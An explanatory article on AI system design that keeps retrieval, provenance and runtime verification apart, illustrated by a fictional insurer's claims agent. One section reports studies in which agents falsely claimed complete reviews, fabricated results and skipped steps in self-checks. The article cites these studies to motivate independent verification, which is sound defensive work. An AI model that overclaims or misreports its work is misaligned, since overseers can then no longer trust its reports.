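# Separating retrieval, provenance tracking and runtime verification in AI systems

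## The parts of the system and why they are kept separate

In an AI system that separates retrieval, provenance tracking and runtime verification, the language model only reads and drafts. One component fetches source material, and another records where each statement and action came from. A third tests actions while the system runs, using rules written in a form that a program can evaluate. These extra components take time and money, so the approach suits work in which mistakes are expensive. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes one such design for fields like legal research, regulated finance and clinical decisions, where an error costs roughly ten times as much as a check. The design is not intended for creative writing.

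### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, often thousands of times. A sentence produced this way can be fluent without being true. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of who is accountable for the errors of such systems, contrasts language models with databases. A database search for a missing record returns nothing, whereas a language model produces an answer even when it lacks the knowledge. Researchers call a fluent but unsupported answer a hallucination. According to the review, models do hedge and decline to answer, but their tone doesn't reliably show whether any evidence supports what they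 say.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can process at one time. In many current models it is a million tokens or more. For anything outside the window, the model can draw only on its training, which almost certainly didn't include a particular customer's insurance policy. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model starts to write. Often a smaller model turns the query and every passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the software returns the few passages whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. Koomullil warns that the similarity scores look precise, but replacing one word of the query with a synonym can change which passages the software returns.

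A model on its own only produces text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments, for example a transfer of a certain sum to a certain account. The surrounding software recognises the call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. A model working in this loop is an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word "harness" for the software that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. According to documentation from Cloudflare, a company that hosts agents, the harness usually also assembles the model's input, including retrieved passages. It usually writes the log too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any test of "an agent" therefore tests the model and the harness together.

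### One claim in six steps

The running example is a fictional insurer's AI agent. It reads a policy and a claim file, decides whether the policy covers the loss, and quotes the deciding clause. It is allowed to pay claims of up to 5,000 euros.

A customer claims 3,800 euros for a kitchen floor that water has ruined. Clause 4.2 of her policy covers water escaping from pipes. Clause 7.3 excludes damage from slow leaks, with an exception for hidden leaks that the customer reports within 14 days of finding them. The plumber's report in the file describes a joint behind the wall that had dripped for months. The customer found the damage on 2 March and reported it on 30 March, 28 days later. That was too late for the exception, so the exclusion applies and the insurer owes nothing.

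When everything works, the claim passes through the system like this:

1. *Fetch.* The retrieval component searches the policy and returns clauses 4.2 and 7.3.
2. *Read.* The harness places both clauses and the claim file in the model's input, and the model processes them.
3. *Draft.* The model writes a decision, "not covered", and quotes clause 7.3.
4. *Check.* A separate program tests any proposed payment against the insurer's rules. The amount may not exceed 5,000 euros, and the decision on file must be "covered".
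5. *Pay.* A payment service transfers money if the checks pass. Here it has nothing to transfer.
6. *Record.* Each component logs what it received and what it did, and the system stores every quotation with a link to the passage it came from. Recording comes last in the list but runs alongside all the other steps.

The model only reads and drafts. In Koomullil's terms, it is a proposer and never makes the final change to anything outside the system. For example, it can propose a payment, but a small program that others can inspect permits or blocks the payment.

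Reading and drafting are hard enough for a language model without other tasks. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, contains 3,780 claim files on car, property and health insurance, which a language model generated from real claim materials and rules. Six models correctly decided whether a claim was payable in 74 to 80 percent of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48 to 73 percent. Claims experts who judged a sample of the cases got 97 percent of the decisions right. The models did far better on single rules, such as whether the customer had disclosed a fact truthfully, with accuracy as high as 95.5 percent. But the best model got every rule right in only 36.9 percent of cases. Most of that drop comes from the number of rules, which averages about 23 per case. With independent errors at a rate of 4.5 percent, only about 35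 percent of cases would have none. Newer models may score higher, but small error rates will still add up over a long chain of judgements.

### Four explanations for one payment

Suppose the insurer finds in June that its agent paid the 3,800 euros after all. At least four things could have gone wrong.

The search may have missed clause 7.3, so the model received only the clause granting cover. Or the model may have received clause 7.3 and misread it, applying the exception to every hidden leak, however late the report. It may also have misquoted the clause, giving a deadline of "40 days" that appears nowhere in the policy. Finally, the model may have correctly written "not covered" in its draft but issued a payment call anyway, which reached the payment service by a route that bypassed the checker.

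The money and the amount are the same each time. The separate records differ:

| Cause | Clauses fetched | Decision in the draft | Quotation against the stored policy | Rule check before payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed clause | 4.2 only | covered | 4.2, matches | passed |
| Misread clause | 4.2 and 7.3 | covered | 7.3, matches | passed |
| False citation | 4.2 and 7.3 | covered | 7.3, does not match | passed |
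| Missing check | 4.2 and 7.3 | not covered | 7.3, matches | no entry |

The retrieval component's log shows a missed clause, the link between a quotation and its source shows a false citation, and a gap in the checker's log shows a missing check. Each cause also needs a different repair. For example, improving the search would not stop an insurer's payments from bypassing the checker.

Misreading is harder to diagnose because no component logs it. An investigator has to rule out the other causes, then read clause 7.3 and judge that the draft got it wrong. The investigator also needs the exact input that reached the model, because the log of fetched clauses may include a clause that the harness later cut to save space.

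Correct payments need the same records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents' work can be traced, observes that even a right answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified. *InsClaimBench* contains cases in which a model reached the right amount but misjudged a step along the way. An insurer that looked only at payments would count these cases as successes until the same mistake led to a wrong payment on a slightly different claim.

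### Why the agent's own account is not enough

If one model did the searching, reading, deciding, checking and reporting, without separate components, its closing message might be "policy reviewed, claim settled, 3,800 euros paid" in all four cases. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome for this reason. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

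*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how far a reader can rely on such messages. It gave twelve models file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and the vetting of a set of mathematical proofs, and compared each final report with the recorded tool calls. All the files fitted into the models' context windows, and the standard was lenient: a file counted as touched once a single line unique to it had reached the model. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had touched every file. The 80.4 percent figure should not be applied directly to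 insurance, because reviewing files differs from deciding claims and because a language model judged which reports were misleading. The 67.9 percent figure needed no such judgement, since it comes directly from the tool records.

Accurate summaries also leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real programming sessions and found that an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. Summaries should be short, so this is not a fault in itself, but nobody can reconstruct a run from one. The researchers could make this comparison only because the harness, not the agent, had logged the tool calls.

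Using a second model to check agents' claims helps less than one might hope. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported agents' claims, then coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they coded as unsupported, and they drew no conclusions from its judgments.

Several recent designs respond by not letting the model give the verdict at all. *StateGate* (2026), a method for long chains of agent steps, addresses agents' tendency to fabricate results and skip steps when they check their own compliance. Its validator checks only the files on disk, not the agent's progress report, and its scheduler releases the instructions and tools for one stage at a time. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), six model roles propose claims, devise tests and audit the evidence, but a deterministic program computes every verdict. The role that extracts the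 claims has no access to the test results, which limits self-confirmation. *L3M* (2026), an agent harness, applies the idea to permissions by letting an agent grant them to the agents it creates but never to itself.

Separation of duties is much older than language models. Accountants have long split a transaction among several people, and *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), written by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, still requires federal managers to consider doing so. It lists authority, custody and accounting as the duties to separate. In the insurer's system, the checker authorises payments, the payment service has custody of the money and the recorder keeps the books, while the model does none of these. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computer security. One of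 them, separation of privilege, favours a lock that needs two keys, held by different people, so that a single accident or betrayal cannot open it. Another, least privilege, gives each program only the permissions its job requires. A third, complete mediation, requires a check on every access, and is the basis of what security engineers call a reference monitor. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson proposed an integrity policy for commercial computing. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises it as based on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

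Separation also has limits. GAO concedes that two employees acting together can defeat any segregation of duties. Software components can fail together if they share an error. For example, if the retrieval component and the quotation check both use an outdated copy of the policy, the check will accept outdated text as correct. Saltzer and Schroeder also put simplicity first on their list because people have to inspect protective code line by line, and each added component gives them more code to inspect.

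### Guarantees, measured rates and the truth

A guarantee holds whenever its assumptions hold. Suppose that every payment passes through the checker, that the checker compares numbers correctly, and that the amount it checks is the amount the bank transfers. Then no payment exceeds 5,000 euros, whatever the model writes, even if someone has manipulated it. An attacker can break the guarantee only by making one of these assumptions false, as in the missing-check case, where payments can bypass the checker.

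A measured rate is the share of trials that succeeded in a particular test, such as the 74 to 80 percent on *InsClaimBench*. It applies to new cases only to the extent that they resemble the test, and the chance of succeeding every time over repeated trials is lower. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of single trials has a 0.75³, or about 42 percent, chance of succeeding three times in a row.

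A system can have both a guarantee and a measured success rate, and the two are easy to confuse. Koomullil built a harness for agents working on files in a sandbox. It guarantees that no action runs until Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has confirmed that the action meets its written preconditions. When Koomullil injected unsafe actions, the harness blocked 67 percent of them, compared with 28 percent for a list of forbidden patterns, but missed the 95 percent target set in advance. The remaining third did not violate the guarantee, because the written preconditions did not cover them.

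This rests on Koomullil's distinction between computational and semantic verification. Computational verification establishes that a result meets a stated specification, given the inputs. For example, a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in clause 7.3, that 30 March is 28 days after 2 March, and that 28 is more than 14. Semantic verification, which Koomullil does not attempt, would establish that the decision is right about the world. Checking the policy text cannot establish whether the plumber's report is honest or whether a court would read the clause as the insurer does. If the customer had wrongly entered 20 March on the form as the day she found the leak, the exception would have applied and the insurer would have paid 3,800 euros it did not owe, even though every component had worked to its specification.

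## Giving the model whole documents or selected passages

When a claim arrives, the insurer's harness can give the model the whole policy, a few passages found by a search, or the whole policy with the passages most likely to be relevant repeated next to the question. Builders had to select passages when context windows held only a few thousand tokens. At 700 tokens a page, a 40-page policy is about 28,000 tokens, less than 3 percent of a million-token window. Selection is therefore now optional for a single policy, but it is still unavoidable for an insurer's whole archive.

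### Supplied, cited and used evidence

Sending whole documents prevents wrong payments caused by a search that misses the relevant clause, but it makes the remaining causes harder to tell apart. With retrieval, the log shows whether the search missed clause 7.3. If the model receives the whole 40-page policy, it can still overlook the clause, and the records look the same as if it had misread it. In both cases, they show that the harness delivered the clause and the model wrote "covered" in the draft.

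A passage in the input is evidence only that the harness supplied it. The model may have answered from something else. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) asked models questions from HotpotQA without giving them any documents. Each answer in HotpotQA needs facts from more than one Wikipedia article, but three models still scored between 0.24 and 0.30 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer that runs from 0 to 1. A model trained on many household policies could likewise guess that this one excludes slow leaks.

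Asking for citations only partly helps. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid two facts in long book texts and asked models for the line numbers behind their answers. One fact was about a character, and the other was general knowledge that connected the character to the question. GPT-5 cited the character fact in 95.1 percent of cases and the general fact in 98.6 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited them in 64.6 and 21.4 percent. Sonnet may have already learned the general fact in training, in which case its citations fairly reflected what it used from the text. Those citations would still be little help to someone checking the whole argument against the file.

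An investigator can test more directly whether the model used clause 7.3 by deleting it, running the claim again and seeing whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, either the model never relied on the clause or another passage led it to the same decision. One repetition is weak evidence, because a model's output can vary between identical runs.

### One question under four conditions

Xia's protocol, from June 2026, applies the same idea to a whole set of questions. The model answers each question four times: with no documents, with the full context, with passages chosen by a search, and with "oracle evidence", which means only the passages that annotators marked as necessary. The instructions and the scoring stay the same. If S is the average score, the share of the evidence's benefit that a condition recovers is

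$$R = \frac{S_{\text{condition}} - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

At R = 1, the model scores as well with the whole documents as with the marked passages alone, and at R = 0, the documents do not improve its score. The ratio is meaningless unless the marked passages improve the score. In HotpotQA, they did not in 9 or 10 of 38 groups of questions, depending on the model.

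Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The two kinds of material gave opposite results, as the F1 scores of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, show:

| Material | No documents | Full context | Retrieved | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts, 4,000 to 16,000 tokens | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |

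On the synthetic texts, giving the model three retrieved passages worked much better than giving it the full context. On HotpotQA it worked worse, probably because the search often found only part of the evidence. Stronger searches that returned 16 passages narrowed the gap, but the full context still worked better.

Xia also varied the length of the synthetic texts. From the full context, Qwen2.5-14B recovered 0.999 of the benefit at 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. This drop may reflect truncated inputs rather than a failure of long-context reading. From 8,000 tokens on, the score nearly halves each time the length doubles, as it would if the model had received only about the last 5,000 tokens of each input. The other two models in this test scored nearly the same at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and evidence near the end was the easiest to recover, which also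 fits. Truncation is only a suspicion, because Xia configured a window of 32,768 tokens. But serving software sometimes shortens long inputs without an error message, and the harness's log would then list text that never reached the model. Comparing the number of tokens sent with the number the model server reports is an easy way to check for this.

### Position and rival statements

Concerns about long inputs predate these tests. In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* showed that models answering from several documents used text in the middle less than text at either end. In 2025, the company Chroma tested 18 leading models and called the decline in performance on longer inputs "context rot". Neither study separated the effects of input length and content.

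In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (May 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues placed a school maths problem among up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of maths problems with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash got 96 percent right with the target problem at the end and 8 percent with it in the middle. When the text was Wikipedia and news prose, putting the problem in the middle did not lower accuracy. Across the first five models tested, 76 percent of the wrong answers with the problem in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, so these errors seem to have come mostly from answering the wrong problem.

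Newer models did somewhat better. When the problem was placed among solved problems at 64,000 tokens, three of four later releases stayed within 6 percentage points of their score with the problem at the end, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32. Among unsolved problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the length. Each score rests on only 50 problems, so the margin of error is up to 14 points, which is small compared with a fall of 88. An insurer can easily fix this, because the test moved the task itself and a harness can always put the question last. At 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual score.

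In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in texts of varying length and asked for the code. When the surrounding text was neutral, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered correctly 96 to 100 percent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with statements in the same format, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. In shorter texts, where Liu could separate the effects of different statements, nearly all the loss came from those that gave the river a different code, while codes for other things did little harm.

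Liu's explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its input. If the evidence has score s* and every other token j has score s_j, the evidence receives the weight

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Thousands of unrelated tokens with low scores barely change the sum, but a few near-copies of the evidence can take much of the weight. Across five models, the measured weight explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss, while the logarithm of length explained at most 8 percent.

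Part of what Liu measured is ambiguity in the text, which makes the result somewhat less damning than it sounds. If a text gives two codes for the river and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. Insurers have the same problem whenever a file holds two editions of a policy. Suppose a customer reported a hidden leak after 28 days, and the older edition allowed 30. Under the old wording, the loss would be payable. The dates on the policy show which edition applies, and ordinary software can remove the expired one before the model reads anything.

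### Evidence that a search leaves out

Selecting passages leaves less text competing with the relevant evidence, but it can discard some of that evidence. In October, Banerjee and colleagues tested a plain similarity search on 609 news articles, using questions that need two to four facts from different articles. The ten top-ranked passages contained at least one needed fact for 82 percent of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19 percent. Some drop is inevitable because each additional fact is another one the search can miss.

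GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60, 48 and 44 percent of questions correctly when given ten retrieved passages. They answered 86, 82 and 78 percent correctly when given the complete source articles plus 20 unrelated ones. This comparison covers only 50 questions and favours full text, because the researchers made sure the right articles were included. A fairer test gave both methods the same eleven research papers. All five frontier models still scored higher with full text, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the test had only 38 answerable questions.

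One reason is that cutting documents into passages separates the text from the details that identify its source. The questions referred to a paper by its author or a few words of its title, and a paragraph from page six usually contains neither. Many insurance documents have the same problem. An amendment that reads "the period in 7.3 is now 21 days" is useless or even harmful without the number of the policy it amends. Banerjee and colleagues did not try searches that rewrite the question or combine word matching with vectors, so their figures apply to one common kind of search and don't establish a limit for retrieval in general.

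These studies' results differ mostly because their tasks differ. Selecting passages works better when a search can easily find the answer and the remaining text is full of competing answers, as in Xia's synthetic documents, while whole documents work better when the answer depends on several facts, some of which don't resemble the question. Both Xia's small models and Banerjee's frontier models did better with whole documents in the second case, which suggests that model size is not the main reason. Size does seem to affect how badly competing answers distract a model. The evidence that length alone hurts performance is the weakest, since its steepest curve may have a technical cause.

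### What frontier models change

The newest models have made much of the older evidence on finding things in long inputs obsolete. In MRCR v2, a test from OpenAI, the tester scatters several requests in identical format, with their responses, through a long distracting text and asks for the n-th one (*Long Context Benchmarks*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with eight such requests, the model GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on inputs of 512,000 to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent. Unlike Liu's test, MRCR v2 specifies in the question which of the similar passages is the right one.

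Long inputs still cause trouble when a task takes several steps. The GraphWalks test gives a model a huge list of connections between points in a network. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports the results for Claude Mythos 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in June. At a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at naming the points that lead directly to a given point, but only 79.4 at searching outwards through the network, down from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens. Ordinary documents of moderate length are easier. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester of models, built AA-LCR to test reasoning across several long documents. In November 2026, the best score on *AA-LCR v1.1* was 88.7 percent, on document sets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

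The test closest to the insurer's work uses medical claim files. Wisedocs' *MLCR v1.1* describes ten synthetic cases written by the company, each with 25,000 to 64,000 tokens and 50 to 150 summaries of medical records. Sixty difficult questions remain private. The scoring separates wrong statements from missing ones, and it counts an absence, such as "no doctor recorded a refusal of surgery", as a finding that a full answer must mention.

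In November, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* reported a best accuracy of 98.9 percent and a best completeness of 64.8 percent, from different models. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest share of answers that passed overall, at 43.9 percent. So the strongest models rarely misstate a long file, but they often leave out something that matters, and an overlooked exclusion is that kind of error. The test does not establish that length causes the omissions, because the models are never given only the relevant records. The grades also depend on the language models used as judges. In Wisedocs' calibration sample, two of these judges agreed on accuracy in 12.9 percent of cases before the company rewrote their instructions, and in 62.3 percent afterwards.

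### A 40-page policy and an archive of 200,000 documents

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The comparison below assumes 256-token passages and leaves out the claim file, which costs the same in every design.

| Input | Tokens | Cost per claim | How clause 7.3 can get lost | What the log can establish |
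|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 2,560 | 2 cents | The search ranks it too low, or the model overlooks it | Whether the search found the clause |
| Whole policy | 28,000 | 22 cents | The model overlooks it | That the model received every clause |
| Whole policy, ten passages repeated | 30,560 | 24 cents | The model overlooks it | Both of these |

Giving the model the whole policy costs about 20 cents more than giving it ten passages, which is also the price of 5,000 tokens of output. If a euro is worth roughly a dollar, preventing one wrong payment of 3,800 euros in about 19,000 claims would cover the extra cost. Caching can reduce that cost, because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the same text is sent again. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a discount of 98 percent, which would cut 22 cents to less than half a cent. *Anthropic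 releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists separate charges for storing text for five minutes or for an hour, so the saving depends on many claims under the same standard wording arriving close together.

Whole policies also help when a decision depends on the absence of a clause, such as one extending the 14 days. Ten passages cannot show that the policy has no such clause, however well the search works.

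Repeating the passages most likely to be relevant costs 2 cents more, and some evidence supports it. *ReContext* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a model's own attention to pick out sentences relevant to the question, then copied them in before the question while leaving the full text in place. Mean accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.30 on eight sets of questions with 128,000-token inputs. The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain may be smaller for a frontier model. The method also needs access to attention weights, which commercial services generally don't offer, but an insurer could instead repeat passages found by an ordinary search. That seems the best choice for a policy of this size, because the model still has the full text if the search is poor, and an auditor can examine the search log.

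The archive needs a different design because it is too large to send whole. At 2,000 tokens each, its 200,000 documents come to 400 million tokens, which would fill 400 windows of a million tokens and cost 3,200 dollars to read once. The insurer has to select documents, but it doesn't need similarity search for all of them. The harness can look up the customer's policy and its amendments by policy number and date, and this exact query returns everything relevant as long as the index is correct. The harness then needs similarity search only for open questions, such as how the insurer decided earlier claims about hidden leaks. For these, it can use matching passages to identify documents and send the best 20 whole, with their titles and dates. That is about 40,000 tokens, or 32 cents. The log should hold the query, the filters, the ranked list and the text finally sent. Even with this log,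 the insurer can show only that this search found no contrary decision, and the archive may still contain one.

### A test on one's own documents

Published scores aren't enough to choose between whole documents and selected passages for a particular collection, but Xia's four conditions work on any set of documents for which the right answers are known.

1. *Collect cases.* Take past claims and have an expert mark every passage needed for each decision. Include claims that depend on several clauses and claims that depend on the absence of one. With 50 claims the margin of error on a score can reach 14 points, and with 400 it is about 5.
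2. *Run the four conditions.* Use the same model, instructions and scoring each time. Check that the model server reports as many tokens as the harness sent.
3. *Calculate the recovered share.* Suppose the model decides 50 percent of claims correctly without documents, 94 percent with the marked passages, 90 percent with whole policies and 72 percent with retrieved passages. Whole policies then recover (90 − 50) / (94 − 50), or 91 percent of the benefit, and retrieval recovers 50 percent.
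4. *Find the weak step.* If the score is poor even with the marked passages, a better search won't help. If only retrieval does badly, check how often it returned all the marked passages. Where it did and the decision was still wrong, the fault lies in the reading.
5. *Disturb the input.* Add an expired edition of the policy with a 30-day deadline, and the decision on the kitchen floor should stay "not covered". Then remove clause 7.3 from the original input, and the decision should change to "covered". If it doesn't, the model was not relying on the clause it quoted.

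## Making retrieval and generation repeatable

Deleting clause 7.3 and running the claim again is informative only if the second run would otherwise have matched the first. Likewise, repeating a March search in June reveals little about the original result if the search now returns different passages for unrelated reasons. Builders can easily make a search repeatable, but making a language model repeatable slows it down and is often impossible when another company hosts the model.

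### How each kind of search works and where it can vary

*Keyword search* relies on an inverted index, a table that lists, for every word, the documents containing it. For the query "slow leak", the software looks up both words, collects the documents and scores them. A common formula, BM25, gives document d the score

$$\sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

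Here f(t,d) counts how often the query word t occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, L is the average length in the collection, and k₁ and b are settings. IDF(t) is a weight, higher for rarer words. Since L and IDF depend on the whole collection, adding a thousand letters about leaks lowers the weight of "leak" and can reorder two unchanged documents. New rules for splitting text into words can also reorder documents.

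*Structured search* retrieves every database record that meets exact conditions, such as all documents for one policy number that were valid on the date of the loss. Each record either matches or doesn't, so the set of results changes only when the records change or when the query contains a value that changes, such as today's date. The order of the results can still vary, because SQL, the usual query language, doesn't guarantee the order of rows unless the query specifies one. If two amendments have the same date, a query for the latest one may return either.

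*Vector search* uses an embedding model to turn the query and the passages into vectors, then compares them. An exact search measures the distance from the query to every passage. An approximate search saves time by skipping most passages, using an index that usually involves random choices. IVF groups the vectors into clusters, starting from random centres, and searches only the clusters nearest the query. HNSW links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. LSH uses random projections to sort similar vectors into the same bucket. Any of these can miss a passage that an exact search would find, and an index built with different random numbers may miss a different one. Rounding can also swap the order of two passages with almost equal scores, and a new embedding model changes every vector.

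### A recipe for deterministic retrieval

Retrieval is deterministic if the same query, settings and corpus snapshot always give the same items in the same order. A builder can achieve this in six steps:

1. *Hash every document.* A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint from a file's content, and changing one comma changes the fingerprint. With fingerprints as identifiers, "policy.pdf" can't quietly come to mean a newer edition.
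2. *Identify the snapshot.* Sort the fingerprints, add that of the index file, and hash the list. The result identifies the whole corpus snapshot. The insurer must also keep the old documents, because a fingerprint can confirm a text but can't restore it.
3. *Pin the model and the settings.* Record the version of the embedding model, the number format, the passage length, the filters and the number of results. A model stored on the insurer's own machines is safer than a hosted one, which the supplier can replace.
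4. *Search exactly or freeze the index.* If exact search is too slow, build the approximate index once and reuse the stored file.
5. *Fix the tie-break.* Sort by score, then by a unique passage number.
6. *Log the returned text word for word*, together with the query, the scores and the snapshot identifier. The text then stays readable after the search software is gone, and a program can compare the model's quotations with it.

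An ordinary server can run an exact search of the insurer's 400-million-token archive in well under a second. Splitting the archive into 256-token passages yields about 1.6 million vectors. Each vector has 768 four-byte numbers, so together they take up 4.8 gigabytes, and a query needs about 1.2 billion multiplications.

The recipe guarantees the same results only for the same query, and an agent often writes its own queries. It may search for "slow leak exclusion" in one run and "gradual water damage" in the next, and even a deterministic search will return different passages. The harness can avoid this by building lookups from the policy number and date. Passages with nearly equal scores may also change order between runs, because a different processor or library version may round the scores differently. The log should therefore include the processor and library version.

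### Versions matter more than random seeds

Engineers who want repeatable results often begin by fixing random seeds, the numbers that start random number generators, because the same seed always produces the same sequence. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this and other precautions matter. Their testing framework, ReproRAG, repeats searches on MS MARCO, a public collection of web passages and queries, and compares the ranked lists.

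In one experiment, Wang, Zhao and colleagues built each type of index five times from the same stored vectors, with fixed seeds, and ran the same queries on each build. Exact search, IVF, HNSW and LSH all returned the same results in the same order every time, even when the researchers searched on a graphics processor (GPU) or divided the collection among four machines. They conclude that approximate search is not a main source of run-to-run randomness, but their evidence supports this only for builds with fixed seeds. An index rebuilt with a new seed could still return different results, which is a reason to store the index file.

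Three embedding models each produced identical vectors in five runs, even without fixed seeds and whether or not the researchers switched on the software's deterministic settings. Leaving those settings off made the models 10 to 15 percent faster. Changing the number format moved the vectors slightly. The 32-bit and ordinary 16-bit versions were about 0.0006 apart, and BF16, a coarser 16-bit format, moved the vectors about ten times as far. Shifts that small should reorder only passages with nearly equal scores.

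Adding documents had a much larger effect. The researchers indexed about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 results for 100 queries, added about 1,980 documents and searched again. On average, a fifth of the original results dropped out of the top 50. With HNSW, the share that remained ranged from 64 to 92 percent across queries. The documents that remained kept the same relative order.

Both results are expected. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so if they were as relevant as the old ones, they would take about a fifth of the places. The old documents kept their order because a vector's distance from the query doesn't depend on the rest of the collection. Keyword scores do depend on it, so the order may not hold in keyword search.

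Changing the embedding model had the largest effect of all, in a test with exact search on 5,000 documents:

| What changed between the two searches | Results in common |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with fixed seeds | 100% |
| About 1,980 documents added to 7,920 | 79 to 81% |
| A different embedding model | 43 to 54% |

Two of the three model pairs included Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general language model not trained for search. The 54 percent for BGE and E5, which are dedicated embedding models, is probably the fairer figure. Much of the disagreement may also concern results near rank 50, which few systems would send to a model. But BGE and E5 still scored only 0.57 out of 1 on a measure of agreement that gives the top ranks more weight.

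An insurer that fixes every seed but overwrites its archive each night has solved the smaller problem, because it still cannot repeat a search on the old archive. If the archive grew by a quarter between March and June, about four of the 20 documents in a repeated search could be new. An investigator would not know whether the March search had missed a document or the document had not yet been added. A single query of the March snapshot would show which.

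### Why the same prompt gives different text at temperature zero

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score z, called a logit. The software turns the logits into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token at random according to them. T is the temperature. Lower values concentrate the probability on the highest scores, and at zero the software simply takes the token with the highest logit. That removes the deliberate randomness, yet the output can still vary.

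For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different responses. The 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

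The differences begin with rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit every time. This is evidence against many engineers' assumption that the order varies because a GPU's parallel cores finish at unpredictable times.

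The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does vary. A GPU program, called a kernel, divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, the kernel splits it between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four rows, each processor has enough work without splitting rows, so one of them computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Other customers' requests can therefore change the last digits of the insurer's logits.

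A tiny shift in token probabilities usually has no visible effect, but it matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A tiny shift reverses their order, and the model then continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again under live load. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost none of the tokens at the same position matched.

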